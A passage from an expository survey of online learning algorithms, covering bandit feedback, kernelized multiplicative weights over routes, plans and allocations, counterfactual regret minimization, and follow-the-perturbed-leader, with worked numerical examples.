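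Multiplicative weights keeps its guarantee against this strongest opponent, so its table is no larger than necessary, up to logarithmic factors. In the method for computing equilibria where one learner faces a column player who always makes the best reply, the column player is this kind of opponent. The low-memory algorithms therefore can't replace the learner unless the game has structure.

### Seeing only one's own loss

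In all of these results, the learner could in principle find out every expert's loss. With bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the expert it chose, and then even the regret grows with $\sqrt N$. The standard method for this case is Exp3, which *Multi-Player Bandits* (2019) credits to Auer and co-authors (2002).

Exp3 runs multiplicative weights on estimated losses. If the learner follows expert $i$ in round $t$, it sets

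$$\hat\ell_t(i) = \frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)}$$

and gives every other expert an estimate of 0. The learner follows expert $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, so the estimate is right on average. But it can be very large. An expert that the learner picks once in a thousand rounds gets an estimate up to 1,000 times its real loss.

The earlier proof shows what this costs. The estimates have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's lemma is no use, but the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ still works. A round then adds $\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\hat\ell_t(i)^2$ to the bound instead of $\eta/8$. If the learner follows expert $i$, the sum equals $\ell_t(i)^2/p_t(i)$. This happens with probability $p_t(i)$, so expert $i$ contributes $\ell_t(i)^2$ on average, which is at most 1. All $N$ experts together contribute at most $N$, and

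$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2} .$$

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$ for the best learning rate. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a larger one, $2\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. Under the smaller bound, the learner needs $4N$ times as many rounds as with full feedback to guarantee the same average regret. For 1,000 experts and a target average regret of 0.05, that is about 5.5 million rounds instead of 1,400.

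Most of this increase is unavoidable. In *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model*, Braverman, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$ for any learner that sees a constant number of losses per round. Unlike the earlier limits on time, this bound holds regardless of computing power, because the learner has to try each expert often enough to notice a small advantage.

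Exp3 also keeps one number per expert, and Braverman and colleagues study learners that don't. If the learner sees two losses per round, its own and one other expert's, it can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors, with memory that is only a power of $\log T$. The guarantee also holds over every stretch of consecutive rounds. With only one loss per round, no learner can guarantee regret much smaller than the length of the stretch, however much memory it has. Seeing the second loss lets the learner check on experts it has abandoned without incurring their losses.

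Over the whole game, a learner that sees one loss per round can still achieve regret of order $N T^{2/3}$ with equally small memory. This bound is less than $T$ only after more than $N^3$ rounds, which is a billion rounds for 1,000 experts. If the best expert's losses arrive in random order, the regret falls to order $\sqrt{NT}$.

The number of experts affects regret much less when they all choose from a short list of actions. Suppose $N$ experts each recommend one of $K$ actions, and the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, prove that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(N/K)}$. Each observed loss gives information about every expert who recommended that action, so $N$ appears only inside the logarithm. The usual algorithm for this problem still stores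 a weight for each of the $N$ experts.

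## Computing with the structure of the strategy set

For a driver crossing the 50-by-50 grid, multiplicative weights can store one number for each of the 5,100 blocks instead of one for each of the $10^{29}$ routes. It still chooses every route with exactly the probability that the full table of route weights would give it. This requires a loss that is a sum over the strategy's parts and a fast way to add up the weights of all the strategies.

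### Losses add, so weights multiply

Write each pure strategy as a vector $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for every part that the strategy uses. If $L[k]$ is the total loss of part $k$ so far and a strategy loses the sum over its parts, then its weight is

$$w(v) = e^{-\eta \sum_{k \in v} L[k]} = \prod_{k \in v} b[k], \qquad b[k] = e^{-\eta L[k]} .$$

The learner stores only the $d$ factors $b[k]$. Multiplying each factor by $e^{-\eta\, \ell_t[k]}$ after a round updates all $N$ weights at once. To turn weights into probabilities, however, it also needs the partition function

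$$Z = \sum_v \prod_{k \in v} b[k] ,$$

which has one term for every strategy.

The exponential form matters here because it turns a sum over the parts of a route into a product with one factor per part. NormalHedge and regret matching weight a strategy by other functions of its regret, which do not split this way, so a learner running them on whole routes would have to list the routes.

The sum is easiest to compute when a strategy consists of independent yes-or-no choices, such as which of $d$ machines to run today. Every combination is then allowed, so the sum factors as $Z = (1+b[1])(1+b[2])\cdots(1+b[d])$. With three machines and factors 1, ½ and ¼, the product is $2 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 = 3.75$, which equals the sum of the eight weights. The learner runs machine $k$ with probability $b[k]/(1+b[k])$, independently of the others. Hedge on $2^d$ strategies is therefore the same as $d$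 separate Hedge learners with two experts each.

### Routes on a small grid

The blocks of a route are not independent choices, because each one has to start where the last one ended. Takimoto and Warmuth (2003), in *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates*, showed how to run multiplicative updates on the paths of a directed graph. Let $Z(u)$ be the sum, over all routes from crossing $u$ to the destination, of the products of their factors. At the destination, $Z = 1$. From any other crossing, a route must begin with one of the outgoing blocks, so

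$$Z(u) = \sum_{u \to w} b[u \to w]\, Z(w) .$$

The learner works backwards from the destination, and the value at the start is the partition function.

The 2-by-2 grid has six routes and 12 blocks. With $\eta = \ln 2$, each unit of total delay halves a block's factor. The table labels each crossing by its number of blocks east and north of the start. Each entry is a block's factor times the value of $Z$ at the far end of the block.

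| Crossing | Going east | Going north | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2), the destination | | | 1 |
| (2,1) | | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| (1,2) | ½ × 1 | | ½ |
| (2,0) | | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| (0,2) | 1 × ½ | | ½ |
| (1,1) | ½ × 1 | 1 × ½ | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 × 1 | ½ × 1 | 1½ |
| (0,1) | 1 × 1 | ¼ × ½ | 1⅛ |
| (0,0), the start | ½ × 1½ | 1 × 1⅛ | 1⅞ |

Listing the routes gives the same total. Three routes each have a total delay of 1 and a weight of ½, and the other three each have a total delay of 3 and a weight of ⅛, so the weights add up to 1⅞.

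To draw a route, the learner starts at (0,0) and picks each block with probability equal to its entry's share of the row. It goes north first with probability $1.125/1.875 = 0.6$. The route north, east, east, north has probability $0.6 \times \frac89 \times \frac12 \times 1 = 0.267$, which is its weight of ½ divided by 1⅞. In general, the values of $Z$ at the intermediate crossings cancel, so a route's probability is the product of its factors divided by $Z$ at the start.

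On the 50-by-50 grid, this takes 5,100 multiplications and 2,500 additions per round. Fixed Share, the rule for tracking a changing best expert, amounts to running the same recursion forwards on a graph with one layer per round.

### The kernel method

Farina and colleagues extend this to any set of zero-one vectors for which someone can compute the partition function. They call the sum a *kernel*. To find the probability that the learner's strategy uses part $k$, set that part's factor to zero and compute the sum again. This deletes every strategy that uses the part, so

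$$x[k] = 1 - \frac{Z \text{ with } b[k] \text{ set to } 0}{Z} .$$

In the grid example, deleting the block that leads north from the start leaves a sum of 0.75, so the probability of using that block is $1 - 0.75/1.875 = 0.6$, as before. With $d$ parts, $d+1$ evaluations of the kernel give all the probabilities. The learner needs to know nothing else about its mixed strategy, since its expected loss is $\sum_k x[k]\,\ell_t[k]$.

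Suppose the learner must choose exactly $m$ of $d$ items. Multiply out

$$(1 + b[1]z)(1+b[2]z)\cdots(1+b[d]z)$$

and read off the coefficient of $z^m$, which adds up the weights of all sets of $m$ items. With factors 1, ½ and ¼, the coefficient of $z^2$ is ⅞, the sum of the weights ½, ¼ and ⅛ of the three pairs. Farina and colleagues build the product once from the left and once from the right, storing the partial results. To delete item $k$, they combine the product of everything before it with the product of everything after it. The work for all $d+1$ sums is of order $d\,m$ when $m$ is at most $d/2$. For choosing 10 items from 100, that is about a thousand steps, up to a constant, while the full table has $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ weights.

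The probabilities exactly match those from the full table, so every guarantee still holds, with $N$ as the number of vectors. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest loss twice, which only changes the factors. CAOH, which adjusts its learning rate to its soft regret, can also run this way because soft regret depends on the strategies only through the logarithm of a partition function.

### Plans in sequential games

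A plan for a game with several moves is also made of parts, which are the actions it prescribes at the points it can reach. The plan's loss is the sum of its actions' losses if we assign each action the losses of the games that end right after it, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to those endings.

Kuhn poker, a standard test game, has three cards: jack, queen and king. Each player receives one. The first player checks or raises, and if the second player raises after a check, the first player must fold or call. For each card, the first player can raise, check and then fold, or check and then call. That makes $3^3 = 27$ plans, made from only 12 actions, four for each card. The weights for one card add up to

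$$Z_{\text{card}} = b_{\text{raise}} + b_{\text{check}}\,(b_{\text{fold}} + b_{\text{call}}) ,$$

and $Z$ is the product of the totals for the three cards. The recursion adds over the player's own actions, since a plan chooses one of them, and multiplies over the events that might follow, since a plan must provide for all of them. If all the factors are 1, each card gives 3 and the product is 27, the number of plans.

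Suppose that with a jack the factors are ½ for raising, 1 for checking, 1 for folding and ¼ for calling. Then $Z_{\text{card}} = 1.75$. The player checks with probability $1.25/1.75$, or 71%, and folds to a raise with probability $1/1.25$, or 80%. It can draw each action at random when it reaches that decision.

Farina and colleagues prove that each round takes time proportional to the number of actions in the player's tree. In the earlier example of ten two-way moves with two possible replies after each, a player who remembers its own moves has a tree of about 350,000 decision points and 700,000 actions. A single plan chooses between two actions at each of the 1,023 points it can reach, so the full table would need $2^{1023}$ weights.

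The regret bound is also smaller than the bounds of older methods that take the same time per round. The table uses the comparison by Farina and colleagues. $A$ is the largest number of actions at any decision point, $D$ is the depth of the tree, and $S$ is the largest number of decision points that one plan can reach. The last column gives the factor that multiplies $\sqrt T$ in each bound for the ten-move example, without constants.

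| Method | Order of regret | Ten two-way moves |
|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | $S\sqrt{A\,T}$ | 1,450 |
| CFR with multiplicative weights | $S\sqrt{T \ln A}$ | 850 |
| Dilated entropy (2020 version) | $2^{D/2} S\sqrt{T \ln A}$ | 27,000 |
| Dilatable global entropy | $S\sqrt{T \ln A}$ | 850 |
| Kernelized multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{S\,T \ln A}$ | 27 |

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) runs a separate learner at each decision point. The two entropies are penalties for mirror descent. CFR and dilated entropy are explained below.

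There are at most $A^S$ plans, so the logarithm of their number is at most $S \ln A$, and the ordinary bound for Hedge then gives the last row. When all players use the optimistic version, each player's regret is of order $S \ln A\,(\ln T)^4$, whereas the bounds for earlier methods grew as $T^{1/4}$. The current strategies also still converge geometrically to the equilibrium when it is unique, at constant learning rates up to ⅛. An older convergence result for sequential games required a rate of at most ⅛ divided by the number of actions in the tree, or about one in 5.6 million for the ten-move example.

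### Drawing from nearly the right distribution

The learner doesn't have to match the method's probabilities exactly. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who draws a strategy each round from a distribution within total variation distance $\delta$ of the right one, which means that the probability of any set of strategies is off by at most $\delta$. If losses are between 0 and 1, this error raises the expected loss in each round by at most $\delta$. Over 10,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.001$ adds at most 10 to the expected regret.

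They apply this to *Colonel Blotto*, a game that Émile Borel described in 1921. Two colonels divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins its value. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, a colonel has about 4.3 trillion possible allocations. An allocation's loss is the sum of its losses on the battlefields, so the allocation can be treated as a route. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025), Maiti, Fan and colleagues construct routes in which each step assigns soldiers to one battlefield, and use them to learn when the colonel sees only the result of its own allocation.

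Let $f_h(s)$ be the sum of the weights of all ways to place $s$ soldiers on the first $h$ battlefields, and $b_h[i]$ the factor for sending $i$ soldiers to battlefield $h$. Then

$$f_h(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s} b_h[i]\, f_{h-1}(s-i) .$$

For $n$ soldiers and $k$ battlefields, filling in the values takes on the order of $n^2 k$ steps, or 100,000 in the example.

Beaglehole and colleagues reduce the dependence on $n$ to a power of $\log n$. Sending more soldiers to a battlefield never increases the loss there, so $f_h(s)$ never decreases as $s$ grows. A staircase function with few steps can therefore approximate it, and the learner stores only the positions of the steps.

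The next table compares their rough running times for computing equilibria with those of earlier algorithms, at a fixed accuracy. The numerical columns use $n = 100$ and $k = 10$ and omit constants. In the security game, a defender protects $k$ of $n$ targets. In the congestion game, each player picks $k$ of $n$ resources and does worse when others pick the same ones. In the ranking duel, two search engines each order $n$ pages, and each tries to rank the page a user wants higher than the other does.

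| Game | Earlier, exact | For $n=100$, $k=10$ | Beaglehole and colleagues, approximate | For $n=100$, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | $n^{13}k^{14}$ | $10^{40}$ | $k^4 (\ln n)^4$ | $4 \times 10^6$ |
| Security | $n^4k^2$ | $10^{10}$ | $k^3 (\ln n)^3$ | $10^5$ |
| Congestion | $nk$ | $10^3$ | $k^4 (\ln n)^3$ | $10^6$ |
| Ranking duel | $n^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ | $n^9$ | $10^{18}$ |

Part of the difference in running time comes from comparing exact algorithms with approximate ones. For congestion games, the new method is slower at this size and finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, whereas the older one finds a Nash equilibrium. Running time also depends heavily on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. The staircase method for Blotto takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, while a version without the staircase takes time $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$ when $n$ is at most of order $k^2$.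 If all the battlefields together are worth 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the example takes about $4 \times 10^6$ steps without the staircase and $3 \times 10^{14}$ with it. The staircase is faster only when the number of soldiers is enormous.

### Random walks

For the security and congestion games, Beaglehole and colleagues use a random walk instead of a recursion. The allowed strategies in these games form the bases of a *matroid*, a family of sets with the same exchange property as the spanning trees of a network. A spanning tree connects all the points without loops. The walk starts from any tree and repeats two steps.

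1. Remove a random link from the tree, which splits it into two pieces.
2. Among all the links that would join the two pieces again, including the one just removed, choose one with probability proportional to its factor $b$.

When two trees differ only in that one contains link $e$ and the other link $f$, the walk's probabilities of moving from the first to the second and back are in the ratio $b[f]$ to $b[e]$. The trees' weights are in the ratio $b[e]$ to $b[f]$, because their other factors are the same. So if each tree's probability is proportional to its weight, the walk moves equally often in both directions, and the distribution doesn't change.

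The walk is useful only if its position soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. Anari, Liu, Oveis Gharan and Vinzant proved in 2019 that this holds for every matroid, with the number of steps roughly proportional to $k$ for sets of $k$ parts. In 2016 Gupta and colleagues had cited matroids for which any deterministic method needs exponentially many steps to count approximately, but this doesn't rule out the random walk. Spanning trees don't need the walk, since Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the weighted count as a determinant.

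In simulations of Colonel Blotto by Beaglehole and colleagues, the walk converged very slowly even for small games. If one colonel has $k$ more soldiers than the other, the stronger colonel can win all $k$ battlefields by sending one more soldier than the opponent to each. A walk that changes only a few battlefields at a time is slow to find such an allocation.

### Continuous strategy sets

If the strategies form a continuum, nobody can write down the table at all. The classic example is Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio* of 1991. Each expert keeps its money split among $m$ stocks in fixed proportions, trading every day to restore them. Its loss for a day is minus the logarithm of the factor by which its money grew, so with a learning rate of 1 its weight is its wealth. The learner divides its money evenly among the experts at the start and lets each one manage its share, so the learner's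 wealth is always the average of the experts' wealth.

Suppose one stock never moves and the other doubles on odd days and halves on even days. After 20 days, both are back at their starting prices. An expert who keeps half its money in each stock gains 12.5% every two days and ends with 3.25 times its money, the most that any fixed split can reach. Without knowing which split is best, the learner ends with the average over all splits, 2.34 times the starting amount.

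For two stocks, a short argument bounds the regret. The wealth of the expert who keeps a fraction $q$ in the first stock is a product of $T$ daily factors. Multiplied out, it is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{T} c_j\, q^j (1-q)^{T-j} ,$$

where $c_j$ adds up, over every way of picking $j$ of the days, the growth from holding the first stock on those days and the second on the others. The average of $q^j(1-q)^{T-j}$ over all $q$ from 0 to 1 is $1/\bigl((T+1)\binom{T}{j}\bigr)$. For any single $q$, it is at most $1/\binom{T}{j}$, because $\binom{T}{j} q^j(1-q)^{T-j}$ is a probability. Each term of the learner's wealth is therefore at least $1/(T+1)$ of the same term for the best expert, and the regret is at most $\ln(T+1)$, or 3.04 for the 20 days. The actual regret was 0.33.

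The argument also shows how to compute the portfolio. Each day, the learner updates the $T+1$ coefficients $c_j$, as it would update a product of $1 + b[k]z$ terms for item sets. With more stocks, there is one coefficient for each way of dividing the $T$ days among them, or about $3 \times 10^{21}$ for ten stocks and 1,000 days. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala later replaced the coefficients with a random walk over the portfolios, which takes polynomial time. The regret bound is the logarithm of the number of coefficients, about 49 here. This allows the learner to fall behind the best fixed split by almost 5% a day over the 1,000 days, so the guarantee means little until the game is much longer.

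Blotto also has a continuous version, in which the players divide a resource, such as money, that they can split as finely as they like. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that restricting the bids to a grid and solving that game can fail however fine the grid is. A strategy on a grid makes some exact bids with positive probability, so an opponent who bids slightly more turns ties into wins. In their example with two battlefields, a player can gain 1/12 of the total value by leaving the grid, even when both players' strategies are an exact equilibrium of the grid game.

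Their algorithm is the first to approximate an equilibrium efficiently for any budgets and any battlefield values that the two players share. It uses a finite set of candidate allocations for one player and a finite set of allocations for the opponent that includes a best reply, in the continuous game, to every mixture of the candidates. Multiplicative weights with dynamic programming then finds the strategies without listing either set. With ten battlefields and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the time bound is about $3 \times 10^8$ arithmetic operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to improve the running-time bounds.

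### Where the weighted count is out of reach

The method can break down when the strategies are rankings. A ranking of $d$ items assigns each item a position, so it has $d$ of the $d^2$ possible parts, which are item-position pairs. Multiplying the factors in each ranking and adding up the products over all rankings gives the *permanent* of the $d \times d$ table of factors. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, so a fast algorithm would also solve a huge range of counting problems that are believed to have no fast algorithm. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found an approximate method based on a random walk, and Beaglehole and colleagues use it for the ranking duel. Drawing one ranking takes on the order of $d^7$ steps, or $10^{14}$ for 100 items.

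Approximate counting can be infeasible too, because it is at least as hard as finding the best strategy. If a learner could draw from the product distribution for any factors, it could make the factors so extreme that the best strategy had more than half of the total weight. A few draws would then almost certainly include that strategy. So there is no efficient method for the tours of a travelling salesman, for instance, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomized algorithms.

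The converse doesn't hold, because finding the best strategy can be easy even when counting the strategies is hard. Suppose that the streets run both ways and a route may not visit a crossing twice. A route planner still finds the quickest route easily, but the backward recursion no longer works, since it would have to remember which crossings the route has already used. Counting such routes exactly is #P-hard.

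Additive losses are just as important, because they make the weight of a strategy a product over its parts. This is no longer true if a route's loss is the delay on its slowest block, or if a colonel cares only about winning most of the battlefields.

A game whose payoffs depend on past play can be hard for any learner. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, study a hospital that audits its temporary staff's access to patient records. A violation costs the hospital more if there have been others recently. The experts are rules that assign an action to each possible history of the last few outcomes, so their number is exponential in the number of histories. If the players see only the outcomes and not each other's actions, no efficient algorithm can bring the average regret to zero, even against an opponent who ignores the hospital's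 play, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. By representing the weights implicitly, Blocki and colleagues can get the average regret below any fixed $\gamma$ in time $n^{O(1/\gamma)}$, where $n$ is the number of histories. This time grows very quickly as $\gamma$ shrinks.

### Keeping probabilities for the parts

A learner can avoid computing the partition function by keeping only the probability $x[k]$ that it uses each part $k$. *Component Hedge*, which Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen introduced in 2010, does this in three steps.

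1. It multiplies each $x[k]$ by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t[k]}$.
2. The result usually doesn't correspond to any mixture of strategies, so the learner replaces it with the closest point that does, measuring distance by relative entropy.
3. It writes this point as a mixture of a few strategies and draws one of them.

Suppose the learner must choose two of three items and starts with probability ⅔ on each. If the losses are 0, 1 and 1 and $\eta = \ln 2$, step 1 gives ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓. These sum to 1⅓ instead of 2, so step 2 multiplies them by 1.5 to get 1, ½ and ½. The learner then picks the first item for certain and one of the other two at random. Hedge on the three pairs would give the items probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the two methods differ.

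Component Hedge has a smaller regret bound than Hedge when each part can lose up to 1 on its own. For choosing $m$ of $d$ items, the usual mirror descent argument gives $m\sqrt{2T \ln(d/m)}$. With 10 of 100 items and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2,150. Hedge's bound is about 3,900, because its losses run from 0 to 10, which makes the bound ten times larger than for losses between 0 and 1.

Step 2 is a convex optimization problem that can be slow, but it is manageable for rankings. The learner keeps $d^2$ probabilities, one for each item and position, and the only constraints are that every row and every column add up to 1. It finds the closest point by scaling the rows and columns in turn until they do. With 20 items, the learner keeps 400 numbers instead of $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ weights, and it does not have to compute a permanent.

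Spanning trees have exponentially many constraints, because a tree can have at most $s-1$ links within each group of $s$ points. Gupta and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the closest point satisfying the constraints, for spanning trees and for other matroids. It starts from a point that satisfies them and raises the probabilities that are furthest behind, all at the same pace. When a constraint stops some probabilities from rising, the algorithm fixes those and continues with the rest.

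### Dilated entropy and Hedge on paths

In a network, the learner can choose the penalty for mirror descent so that the result is Hedge itself. Let $x[e]$ be the probability that the route uses block $e$, and $x[u]$ the probability that it passes crossing $u$. The *dilated entropy* is

$$\psi(x) = \sum_u \sum_{e \text{ out of } u} x[e] \ln \frac{x[e]}{x[u]} .$$

Apart from its sign, this is the sum of the entropies of the choice at each crossing, each weighted by the probability of getting there. In the 2-by-2 grid above, the crossings contribute 0.673 at the start, 0.209 at (0,1), 0.255 at (1,0) and 0.462 at (1,1). These add up to 1.599, which is also the entropy of the distribution over the six routes. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* proves that the weighted sum always equals the entropy over routes when the learner picks each block without regard to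 how it reached the crossing.

The 2025 paper also proves that mirror descent with this penalty and a constant learning rate produces the same probabilities in every round as Hedge on the full list of routes. Its proof compares the conditions that the two optimal solutions must satisfy, but the result can be explained more directly using the entropy penalty described earlier.

1. Hedge minimizes past loss plus $1/\eta$ times the negative entropy, over all distributions on routes.
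2. The past loss depends only on the block probabilities. Among all the distributions with the same block probabilities, Hedge therefore prefers the one with the highest entropy.
3. That is the distribution that ignores how the route reached each crossing, and its entropy is $-\psi(x)$.
4. Hedge's problem is therefore the same as minimizing past loss plus $\psi(x)/\eta$ over the block probabilities alone.

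With a constant rate, mirror descent solves the problem in step 4. Its result could differ only if the solution were on the boundary, where some block has probability zero, and this can't happen because the slope of $\psi$ becomes infinite there.

Sequential games were the first case. Bai and co-authors showed in 2022 that one version of dilated entropy reproduces Hedge on the plans of such a game. Fan, Kroer and Farina derived the matching regret bound directly from mirror descent in 2024. The much larger bound in the table above is for an earlier version of dilated entropy, which weights the local entropies differently.

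### A learner at every decision point

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich and co-authors published in 2007, divides a sequential game into small problems by putting a separate no-regret learner at each of the player's decision points. Each learner's experts are only the actions available at that point. The loss of an action is the expected loss from taking it and then following the current strategy. CFR weights this loss by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. In Kuhn poker, the learner that decides whether to fold or call with a jack therefore keeps learning even if the player almost always bets first and so rarely faces that choice.

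Low regret at every decision point gives low regret in the whole game, because the total regret towards a plan is exactly the sum of the local regrets at the points the plan can reach. For example, suppose the plan is to check with a jack and then call a raise. Changing only the opening action to a check, and keeping the current strategy afterwards, changes the loss by the opening learner's regret towards checking. Also calling the raise changes the loss further by the second learner's regret towards calling. A plan can reach at most $S$ points, which gives the factor $S$ in the CFR bounds. Kernelized multiplicative weights treats the choice of plan as a single problem and has a factor of only $\sqrt S$.

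Even so, CFR performs best in practice in most games, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. Its usual local learner is regret matching, which needs no learning rate. With only a few actions at each decision point, the factor of $\sqrt A$ in its bound is small. In 2015, Bowling and co-authors used a variant that resets negative regrets to zero after each round to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly. That game has more than ten trillion decision points, even after merging equivalent ones.

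Farina and colleagues compared two variants of CFR with the optimistic version of the kernel method on small poker games with three and four players. The kernel method's regret levelled off, while the regret of both CFR variants kept growing. In one game, however, the kernel method diverged at the largest of the four learning rates tested.

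## Using a best-response oracle in place of the table

A route planner can find the quickest way through a city of two-way streets, but nobody knows a fast way to add up the weights of all the routes. *Follow-the-perturbed-leader*, Hannan's method from 1957, needs only a best-response oracle, such as the planner. In each round, the learner adds random noise to the record of past losses, uses the oracle to find the strategy that does best on the noisy record, and plays that strategy without computing any probabilities.

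With separate Gumbel noise for every strategy, this is exactly multiplicative weights. But the 50-by-50 grid has $10^{29}$ routes, and no learner can draw that many noise values. A planner couldn't use those values anyway, because it takes a delay for each block, not for each route.

### One noise value per part

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, add the noise to the parts instead. As in the last section, a strategy is a vector $v$ with one entry for each of the $d$ parts, and it loses $v \cdot \ell_t$ in round $t$. Let $L_{t-1}$ be the parts' total losses before that round. The learner draws $d$ independent noise values, each uniform between 0 and $B$, and plays the strategy with the smallest

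$$v \cdot (L_{t-1} + z) ,$$

where $z$ is the vector of noise values. On the grid, this means adding a random delay to each of the 5,100 blocks and running the planner once.

The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that already knows the losses of round $t$ and plays the best strategy for $L_t + z$.

1. Treat the noise as the losses of an extra round before the game. By the lemma of Hannan's from the first section, the imaginary learner does at least as well as the best fixed strategy if the extra round counts. Leaving that round out adds at most $DB$ to its regret, where $D$ is the largest distance between two strategies, measured by summing the absolute differences over all parts.
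2. The point $L_{t-1} + z$ is uniformly random in a cube of side $B$, and $L_t + z$ is uniformly random in the same cube shifted by $\ell_t$. If the absolute values of the parts' losses in a round add up to at most $A$, the two cubes overlap except for a fraction of at most $A/B$. On the overlap, both learners choose in the same way. Elsewhere, the real learner loses at most $R$ more, where $R$ is the most a strategy can lose in a round.
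3. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most $DB + RAT/B$. The best choice of $B$ gives

$$R_T \le 2\sqrt{DRAT} .$$

This argument does not involve the number of strategies. The planner's answer depends only on the $d$ numbers in the noisy record, so noise that masks the latest change in those numbers masks it for every route. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can let the noise grow in proportion to $\sqrt t$, as Hannan did, and the bound becomes $\sqrt 2$ times as large.

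For example, in the two-expert sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, the totals differ by only ½ and the lead changes in every round. For 10,000 rounds, the best noise range is 0 to about 71, so the half-point rarely decides which expert the learner follows. The learner follows the current leader, which is about to lose, with probability 50.7% instead of 100%. Its regret is about 71, compared with about 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

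For the 50-by-50 grid with block delays between 0 and 1, $D$ is 200, $R$ is 100 and $A$ is 5,100. The bound guarantees an average regret of 5% of the longest possible delay after about 16 million rounds, whereas Hedge needs 13,400. Much of that difference comes from the proof, since a later analysis gives regret of order $m^{3/2}\sqrt{T \ln d}$ when each strategy uses at most $m$ of the $d$ parts, the same order as Hedge's bound.

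The learner doesn't have to call the planner in every round. Kalai and Vempala's "lazy" version draws one random grid of points with spacing $B$ at the start. Each round's cube contains exactly one grid point, which the learner uses as its noisy record. The point changes only when the moving cube no longer contains it, which happens with probability at most $A/B$ per round. The learner would therefore call the planner in at most 2.5% of the 16 million rounds on average. The method works only against an oblivious opponent, because the grid never changes.

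This matters when changing strategy takes a lot of computation. A search tree keeps items in order, and looking one up takes as many comparisons as the item's depth in the tree. Finding the best tree for a given record of lookups takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ items, so doing it before every lookup is impractical. With 100 items and a million lookups, the lazy learner rebuilds its tree about 10,000 times, and each lookup takes on average at most two more comparisons than in the best fixed tree.

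### Auctions, where the oracle's question is hard

The cube argument applies only when the losses are linear in a short list of numbers. For arbitrary losses, Hazan and Koren showed that even a learner with an oracle needs total time of order $\sqrt N$. In some problems, the oracle's question is itself hard to answer.

In *Learning in Auctions*, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) study a bidder in many simultaneous second-price auctions, one for each item. The highest bidder for an item wins it and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder wants only one item and doesn't care which. With 20 items and ten possible bids for each, the bidder has $10^{20}$ strategies. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that no learner can achieve low regret here in polynomial time unless NP-hard problems have fast randomized algorithms.

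The proof starts with a bidder who has a list of past prices and wants the best fixed bids against them. Suppose every item cost either 1 or far too much in each past round, and all items were cheap equally often. A moderate bid on an item wins it in exactly the rounds when it was cheap. The bidder wants at least one item in every round but pays for each extra one. The bidder should therefore bid on the smallest set of items that includes a cheap one in every round. Finding that set is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

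A low-regret learner would solve this problem indirectly if it bid repeatedly against rounds drawn at random from the list. Its average profit can't be much below that of the best fixed bids, because its regret is low, or much above, because it can't predict the next draw. Its average profit is therefore a close enough estimate of what the best bids earn to solve set cover. The same reasoning applies to any problem in which even approximating the best reply to a known list is hard.

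Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker benchmark, *no-envy learning*, which compares the bidder with someone who buys one fixed bundle in every round at its average price. Suppose an item is worth 4 and costs 1 in half of the rounds and 10 in the others. A fixed bid of 4 earns 1.5 per round on average, but buying the item every time loses 1.5, so a no-envy learner only has to break even. If all bidders meet this much lower standard, the total value they get from the items is still, on average, at least half the best possible, apart from a term that vanishes over time. The result covers every bidder for whom an extra item is worth less the more items they already have.

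Their algorithm needs an oracle that finds the best bundle at given prices. The algorithm adds one made-up set of random prices to the history and uses the oracle to find the best bundle against all of it. Because this noise is itself a set of prices, the oracle can already handle it.

### A few noise values for every strategy

Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, turn fake history into a general method. The learner's payoff in a round, between 0 and 1, can depend on its strategy and the opponent's action in any way. The learner draws a small number $k$ of noise values. A matrix with $N$ rows and $k$ columns has a row of weights between 0 and 1 for each strategy, and the strategy's perturbation is the sum of the noise values with those weights. The learner never writes the matrix down, but the matrix must satisfy two conditions.

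- It must be *admissible*: no two rows are the same, each column contains at most $\kappa$ different values, and different values in a column are at least $\delta$ apart.
- It must be *implementable*: for each column there is a short weighted list of opponent actions on which any two strategies' payoffs differ by exactly as much as their entries in that column.

Implementability lets the learner use an ordinary oracle. The learner multiplies each column's list by that column's noise value, adds all the lists to the real history, and asks the oracle for the best strategy against the combined history.

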